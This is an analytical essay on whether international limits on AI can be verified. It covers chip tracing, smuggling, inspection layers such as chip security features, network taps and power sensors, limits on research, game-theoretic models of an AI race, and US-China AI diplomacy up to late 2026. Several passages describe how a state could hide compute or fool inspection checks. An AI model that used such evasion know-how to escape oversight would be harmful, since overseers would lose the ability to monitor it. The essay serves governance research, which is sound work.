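Sales records and other public information reveal who owns most existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house just 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites.

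Satellites can find large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or big chillers, which stand out beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. Smaller sites are harder to identify because a site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

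Electricity records have the same limitation. A power company would notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too. A 100-chip site uses too little power to stand out among millions of commercial customers. A foreign government would also need the power company's cooperation to see the records.

These figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide. If a state is hiding its computing sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a state could build underground or underwater. But the state would have to hire specialist contractors, who might reveal the project.

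Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can evade controls. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its best AI chips and has denied licences for China by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Yet CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counted six news outlets that had independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling, involving tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, based on thousands of procurement documents, reports that the Chinese military is acquiring advanced American chips.

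Many smuggled chips probably serve ordinary Chinese businesses rather than secret projects, and those businesses might declare them under an agreement that made them legal. The smugglers also had to evade only one government, whereas under an agreement both governments would be looking. But most of the smugglers were private traders, and a state that planned a diversion in advance should be able to do better.

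### Checking what declared chips are doing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use. Inspectors can count machines, look for hidden rooms and check that nobody has removed any chips. But visits take a lot of labour, and inspectors don't see what happens between them. A chip also looks the same whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors need instruments or informants to learn what it is doing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of such checks, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

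| Layer | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The code, data and model that each chip used | Anything on a chip whose protection someone has broken | Some chips have early versions, probably not secure enough |
| Taps on network cables | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Encrypted traffic, and work inside a single machine | Designs and plans for small demonstrations |
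| Sensors outside the chip | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Jobs smaller than the margin of error | Early laboratory tests |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach an employee knows about | Projects with a few loyal staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | The same, through slips and contradictions | Good liars | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Breaches at declared and secret sites | Well-guarded projects | In use, with uncertain results |

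A chip with the right security features would sign a record of everything it ran, using a secret key that the chip's owner couldn't read. Related features let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But people keep breaking such features. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student defeated an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

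Other methods avoid trusting the chip. To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen stretches of it on their own computers and see whether they got nearly the same weights. That would be good evidence that the run took place, although a cheat might design data to fool the test. It wouldn't rule out other, undeclared work on the same chips. To check for that, inspectors would measure how much power the chips drew and compare it with what the declared work should need.

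Sensors accurate enough to enforce a high limit on computation at a site could be useless for enforcing a low one. If they measured the work of 100,000 H100s to within 5%, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips would reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about six days, but would need nearly 16 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Researchers have only begun to test whether compliance can be checked. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) described measurements of the current flowing to an Nvidia H200, including periods when training was hidden in work declared as serving users. This is the right sort of test, but a data centre has thousands of chips, and its owner may have spent years preparing to deceive the sensors.

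Network taps are also close to a first demonstration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and the owner keeps the data. An inspector can later pick any fingerprint and demand the data behind it, and the owner can't substitute something harmless because the fingerprint wouldn't match. A secured facility then examines the data without revealing it to the rival state. The design aims to stop an owner from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. It covers only the cables, so guards would still have to search people for disks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much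 as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Monitoring can conflict with security. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people met in Berkeley to plan a prototype and found a possible conflict with level 5 security, which calls for encrypted network traffic. Taps inside a data centre can't read encrypted traffic without the key, and each extra copy of the key increases the risk that a spy will steal it. The group discussed ways around this but had not yet published a design.

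Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups building the technology, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it could be ready in one to two years. That seems optimistic for a field that Cankaya calls tiny and short of people and funding. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every way of cheating they thought of, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

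### What employees know

Checks that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. It is hard for hundreds of people to keep a crime secret, particularly if one of them can become rich by reporting it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers' families and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer couldn't easily tell who had talked.

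A state could try to keep a project secret by using a small, carefully chosen team and watching it closely. This is easier if AI systems do most of the research, because the project needs fewer researchers, but it would still need people to build and maintain the data centre. National intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the other state's consent, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing. But nobody outside the agencies can say how well this would work.

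### How far a covert project could get

Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and the makers' customer records could be used to find the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million chips to remain unaccounted for, about 5% of the stock they describe. But they relied on public information, and governments could demand private records, so 98.5% is plausible. The estimate still assumes that the records are accurate, and a state planning to cheat could start falsifying them before it signed.

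The missing 1.5% is a lot of computing power. In an illustrative world stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% is 150,000 chips. At 4×10¹⁴ FLOP a second each, they perform 6×10¹⁹ FLOP a second in total.

| Limit | Time for 150,000 hidden chips to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | Under five hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's ceiling) | About 190 days |

There are roughly 280 million H100-equivalents in Plan A's story. Tracing 98.5% of them would leave 4.2 million untraced, which could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a week. That level of tracing therefore wouldn't enforce either limit on a state that had hidden the remaining chips.

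Plan A accepts that a covert project could train large models but argues that it would be too slow to gain a decisive advantage. It estimates that a state that began diverting chips a year before the deal would end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. Even with that share, it expects the state's project to have only about a thirtieth of the computing power that each leading laboratory had before the deal. Work that took such a laboratory 100 days would take the covert project 3,000 days, or more than eight years. The project would also struggle to replace failed chips. It couldn't easily get help from the best legally available AI systems, because monitors would watch for people using them to do AI research. Plan A puts the chance that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 at about 10%.

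This estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, which is close to the usual figure, the project would make up a thirtyfold shortage of chips in just over three years. Its 3,000-day job would then take about 100 days. That would only bring it level with a laboratory from before the deal, and the legal projects would have moved on. Still, failing to slow algorithmic progress would undermine the estimate of more than a decade, which is why Plan A puts so much effort into slowing that progress.

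A critic in the discussion under *AI 2040* expects someone to discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Counting chips would then verify almost nothing. A defender of the plan replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress helps only at large scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery. The critic would stop researchers from publishing their ideas and have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and each could use it in secret. The critic agreed that this would probably still end in disaster and hoped only for a delay.

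### Why research is harder to check than chips

Any limit on algorithms has to cover research, which leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher asks how governments could check such a limit. He cites an analysis of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s perform that many operations in less than four days. The MIRI draft, of which Scher is the lead author, lets people keep up to 16 of these chips unmonitored. Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster.

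A few things make the task easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs more chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Most of them would probably obey a law against doing so, and investors would put their money elsewhere. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

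He lists 28 possible measures, several of which are for companies that openly do related work. AI systems could read these companies' code, experiment logs and documents, and tell inspectors only about suspected breaches. The inspectors would have to make sure the company had handed over all its code and hadn't tricked the AI reviewer. Auditors could also work inside the company full time, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

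Scher would find secret projects mainly through whistleblowers and intelligence, backed by search warrants and sting operations in which officials pretend to recruit for an illegal project. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No state has ever used this power, so states might not dare to use a similar one in an AI agreement.

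One of the more promising measures is for inspectors to review every training run on monitored chips for undeclared methods. This could expose a covert team's work without inspectors having to find its laboratory. The team might invent a better algorithm on eight chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of it, and most large clusters would be under inspection. The review would not stop a team that also had a large secret data centre.

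Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, and expects AI to make it worse. A covert project today needs both chips and rare experts, so investigators can look for either, but once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips. Many other measures, especially those that check how chips are used, need a lot of development before anyone can rely on them. Scher also warns that governments could use verification powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is uncertain how easy it would be to verify limits on research.

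### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models make compliance harder to check. To automate forbidden research, a covert team needs unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. If the weights are public, the team doesn't need to steal them, and it can remove any training that makes the model refuse. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the team's activity could be too small to exceed a sensor's margin of error, or could take place in a building that no satellite would pick out.

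Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, but it couldn't recall those already in circulation. In July 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if the trend continued. Parties to an agreement that took effect after that would have to assume that every state and many private groups already had models that capable. Whether this would defeat the agreement depends on how much AI research such models can do on a few hundred chips without human help, which nobody has publicly measured.

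Published weights do help inspectors in one respect. If a data centre operator declares that it is running an open-weight model, inspectors can run the same model themselves and compare the answers. With a secret model, they need a secured facility or a trustworthy chip to do that.

### The trials that would settle most of this

The most useful prototype would be a working data centre fitted with taps and sensors, in which the owner tries to cheat. A cluster of at least a thousand chips would do ordinary commercial work for several months, and the owner would hide forbidden training among it on randomly chosen dates. Inspectors from a rival organisation would have to identify when the training took place, using only the taps, the sensors and reruns of the declared work. Meanwhile, a third team would try to use the taps and sensors to steal the owner's secrets.

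Inspectors would need a very low rate of false alarms. If each of 1,000 data centres had a monthly check with a 1% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 120 false alarms a year. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an ambiguous finding with a request for clarification, then a closer investigation and, if necessary, a temporary pause. That might work for a handful of cases a year, but with 120, inspectors could easily miss a real breach. Chinese and American teams should each take a turn as owner and inspector. This may be hard to arrange soon, because Cankaya found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties.

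A second trial could test the 98.5% estimate. Inspectors would draw 1,000 serial numbers at random from the factories' records and ask the owners to produce the chips. If 15 were missing, the estimate would look about right, though the true share missing could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.8% to 2.5%. If the owners produced all 1,000, the inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% were missing. The trial would require chip identifiers that are hard to forge and complete factory records. Governments could begin with their own companies, without waiting for a treaty.

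## Why rival states find limits hard to agree

Even perfect inspections would be useless if neither government wanted to sign an agreement. A simple game shows why they might refuse. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

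| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each choose whether to race or restrain their AI development. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking its word. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and many people see AI competition this way. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

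### If racing endangers both

The table leaves out the danger that a racing state loses control of what it builds, which would harm its rival as well. Suppose that a race by either state or both does expected harm *d* to each. Racing alone then brings 4 − *d*, so if *d* is more than 1, a state whose rival restrains does better to restrain too. But a state whose rival races faces the harm whatever it does, and still does better to race, since 1 − *d* is more than 0 − *d*.

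Joint restraint and a joint race are now both stable, and each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a state does better to show restraint if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than 1/*d*. That threshold is 50% if *d* is 2 and 20% if *d* is 5.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same two situations in a fuller model, written for RAND, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. A state's gain from hurrying is the increase in its chance of being first, multiplied by how much more being first is worth than being second. If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and hurrying raises the chance of being first from 50% to 70%, the gain is 1.6. Leaders who think the harm from the shared danger is smaller than that gain are in a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think it is larger have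 a reason to cooperate if they can trust each other. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), found that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

People usually favour racing to build superintelligence because they expect it to give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this assumption counts against racing, because if it is true, a race would greatly increase the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. They conclude that rival states face a trust dilemma, which cooperation can solve.

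Trust is scarce, however. In CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), an American researcher describes talking to retired Chinese military leaders who saw the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. American observers doubted that China was serious about those negotiations because it defined the weapons so narrowly. Mistaken suspicions can be enough to start a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that races because it assumes China is already racing may start the race itself.

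### Restraint over many years

Rivals meet more than once, so each can punish the other for a breach. Suppose the two states play the original game every year, and each shows restraint until the other races, and then races every year after that. A state that breaks the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 this year, but 1 instead of 3 in every later year. Let *w* be the weight it gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total and a breach is worth 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so restraint is at least as good if *w* is at least one third. A government that cared about next year only half as much as this year would keep the agreement.

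Slow detection makes this harder. If a breach stays hidden for *n* years, *w*ⁿ must be at least one third, so a four-year delay would require a weight *w* of at least about 0.76.

The reasoning also depends on the victim still being able to punish the cheat. If a single breach won a decisive and lasting advantage, the cheat would get 4 every year without being punished, so no amount of concern for the future would deter cheating. Even a chance of such an advantage makes the limits harder to sustain. If a breach has a probability *q* of permanent victory, the weight a government must give the future rises to 1/(3(1 − *q*)). At *q* = ½ it is two thirds, and at *q* = ⅔ it reaches 1, which is impossible for a government that discounts the future at all.

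Abraham and colleagues add that the arrival of AGI would end the repeated game between rival states. When the benefit of being first outweighs the shared danger, leaders who expect AGI soon have little future cooperation to lose by racing. If they think AGI is far off, restraint can last, as long as a year of joint restraint is better for them than a year of joint racing.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would be decisive against a nuclear power. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that the attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Otherwise it would need a near-perfect missile defence, which a rival could evade by smuggling bombs in. He points out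 that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy.

If Fearon is right, the victim of a breach would keep the means to respond, and limits would be easier to maintain than the pessimistic calculation suggests. But leaders act on what they believe, and he accepts that even modest improvements in first-strike ability could make a crisis more dangerous. His argument also covers only what a state could do with AI it controls. Rendall and colleagues object that he discounts superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, though that doesn't make it improbable.

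### How many rivals there are, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. When *μ* is high, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

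If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), and it falls to zero once *μ* reaches *en*. Two longer formulas apply when teams know more. The table shows the results of all three formulas for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
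| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose has less reason to be careful. Knowing rivals' progress also increases the danger, since a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Reducing the enmity between teams, *e*, to ½ lowers the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

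More rivals can also make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = ½, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

Schmidt's no-surprise rule and similar plans would tell each side how far the other had got, which might make a close race more reckless if there were no limit. However, the teams in the model can't make agreements. States that have agreed on a limit need information about each other to enforce it, so the model is a better argument against sharing progress reports alone than against inspections.

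### Inspection and secrecy

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse to let rivals inspect them because the inspectors would see too much. They think the usual explanation for failed arms control, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival look.

In their model, monitoring must catch cheating reliably enough to deter it, and it must be more reliable if a cheat could arm quickly or gain a lot. But it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If catching cheats requires more openness than a state can safely allow, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because both sides would save the cost of arming.

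Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. The powers never agreed on limits for their armies and air forces. Those limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, or what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

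Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

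Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

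Guarded AI sites would be hard to inspect for the same reason Saddam's palaces were. The building where inspectors looked for a forbidden training run would also hold model weights, training methods and perhaps unpublished ways to attack the inspectors' own country. Some inspectors might be the kind of spies that RAND's security level 5 is meant to keep out. Coe and Vaynman expect more difficulty at military sites than at civilian firms, so moving the strongest systems to army bases, as Schmidt predicted, would make an agreement harder to reach.

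Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the theory to AI in another chapter of the Perry World House volume. They reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They argue that checking a general-purpose model could expose the algorithms and data behind much of a country's economy and defence, whereas a visit to a power reactor reveals little about the country's other forces. They propose that leading states and companies keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks, so that some military uses could still be limited. This would replace attempts to limit AI itself.

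Some limits seem easier for rival states to agree on than others. The missile treaty became possible when its designers restricted what inspectors could see, and engineers working on network taps for data centres are trying to do something similar. An inspector can count chips without learning what the owner has discovered. Limits on research are much less promising, because inspectors would need to see the methods that the owner most wants to hide.

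### Five precedents

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would have broad access, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. The plan failed over the order of these steps. Baruch's order would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet order would have disarmed the United States before it could check anything. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

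The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed to restrain the Soviet Union because it provided for no inspections. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union signed too and then expanded its programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people, so whistleblowers might not expose a covert AI project in a closed state, even if many people work on it. The desire for secrecy has also hindered attempts to add inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, partly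 to protect its biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

The New START nuclear treaty collapsed despite working inspections, mainly because it depended on a relationship between the United States and Russia that the war in Ukraine had wrecked. The two countries signed it in 2010, limiting each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowing up to 18 inspections a year. In 2021 the Biden administration extended it unconditionally for five years, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks, according to the American think tank CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

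A change of government ended American participation in the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. Barack Obama had made the deal without asking the Senate to ratify it, and Donald Trump withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. The design of the deal fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. It gave inspectors close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but no routine access to military bases, where they might have learned things useful for choosing targets. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that inspectors had monitored. Whether or not the inspections helped the attackers, other governments are likely to remember this when asked to open their own sensitive sites to inspectors.

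The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their warships had followed each other so closely that some collided. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement has outlasted the Soviet Union because each captain could see what the other was doing and neither side had to give up a weapon. Similar rules for AI might require a government to warn its rival about an escaped agent. They would be fairly easy to agree on, but they wouldn't stop anyone from building a more dangerous system.

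Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore seems better at explaining which agreements states can make than how long those agreements last. Better inspection technology might have exposed the Soviet biological programme, but it wouldn't have saved New START or the Iran deal.

### Where AI differs from weapons

Arms control usually saves money, and in Coe and Vaynman's model this saving makes a deal worthwhile. A limit on AI might instead cost both sides money, because companies can sell what they build. The historian Niall Ferguson puts the AI industry's capital spending at up to $9 trillion over the next five years (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). A year of joint restraint may therefore pay less than a year of racing, unless leaders think the danger is large. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on their armies easier to check by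 banning all motor vehicles, but the civilian economy would have suffered. A ban on all large training runs would be easy to check for the same reason, but it would also hurt the civilian economy.

The games above treat each state as a single player, but private companies do most of the development. Ferguson describes a race between companies within the race between states, and compares the American companies to the rival mafia families in *The Godfather*. The companies also influence what their government wants. An American political committee with support from the AI industry has raised more than $125 million and argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States. Ferguson hopes that an agreement between the two governments would reduce the pressure on companies to behave ruthlessly.

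AI changes much faster than battleships did. A state that discovered an illegal battleship had years to respond, but a new training method can spread through a company within weeks. Rendall and colleagues add that because AI is hard to count and test, two rival governments may disagree about who is ahead. Revising the limit often would also give an unhappy government repeated chances to leave the agreement.

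The two countries would start from unequal positions, which affects their willingness to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their systems safe. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which small differences in capability matter a great deal. It shows how bad a catastrophe has to be, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe victory, before a state will pause.

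| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning if both pause | 0 (always pauses) | 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning if both pause | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Suppose two rival states each think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning the race safely would be good. If they are equally advanced, they could keep to a joint pause. If one is far ahead, it will pause, but the other will race, because cutting corners on safety is its best hope of catching up. These results come from a model in which a pause removes all the danger and one of the states later completes the technology safely, so they support a temporary slowdown better than an indefinite ban.

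Ferguson expects the state that is behind to be more willing to agree to limits. He recalls that the Soviet Union didn't feel ready to discuss limits on strategic forces until it had caught up with the United States, but he thinks China needs an agreement now because it is behind and vulnerable to a pre-emptive American attack. His argument depends on Chinese leaders fearing an attack more than they hope to catch up. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1946, but it rejected Baruch's terms and built a bomb.

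The terms are also harder to choose when one side is ahead, an objection Friedman raised to Plan A. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urged the US government "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". That statement is unlikely to persuade Beijing that a freeze at today's levels would be fair. In 1922 the naval powers agreed to unequal limits, setting the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its share and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

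## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other of AI incidents and, according to the US government, to keep people involved in some military decisions. Neither government has announced any limits on which AI systems the two countries may build.

| Meeting | What came of it | Whose account | What it affects |
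|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | One day of talks | Each side's own | Nothing beyond the talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' | Use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for a government dialogue on AI | Reports from both countries | Talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments', in separate texts | Talks and reporting |
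| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's | Unclear |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must be involved in military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's | Use |

### Talks under Biden

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had arranged at a summit the previous November. The two delegations issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office. In 2024 each country also co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, but neither resolution is binding.

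In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022, so only China's commitment was new.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had promised more in its 2022 nuclear review, which committed it to keeping a person involved in every action critical to informing the president's decision or carrying it out. If an AI system mistook a rocket test for an attack and a president launched missiles because of its warning, a person would still have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires. Neither government proposed a way for the other to check that it was keeping its word.

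### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted in July that this would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. Bessent also spoke in May of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, but China's published list of results from the September summit doesn't include such a protocol.

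China's commerce ministry said the first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used these meetings to press for an incident channel. Stan reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

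Diplomats and security officials held the Geneva talks. Moving AI into the trade talks brings in more powerful officials who meet often. It also makes it easier to exchange a safety measure for lower tariffs or looser chip controls, which is the kind of bargain Sheehan warned against.

On 24 September, as the summit began, Trump said he expected no moves towards AI guardrails. He said AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), quoting Bloomberg).

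### The two September texts

The two governments described the results of the summit in separate statements. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, Washington time. Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. The American wording below is from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

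| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
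| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such item |

The texts are so alike that officials probably negotiated the wording together. They differ slightly on the date, so a meeting in October would have fit the American version but not the Chinese one. Both refer to the "next" exchange because the first had taken place at the trade talks. Neither text contains any limits, a deadline for opening the channel, or a penalty for failing to use it.

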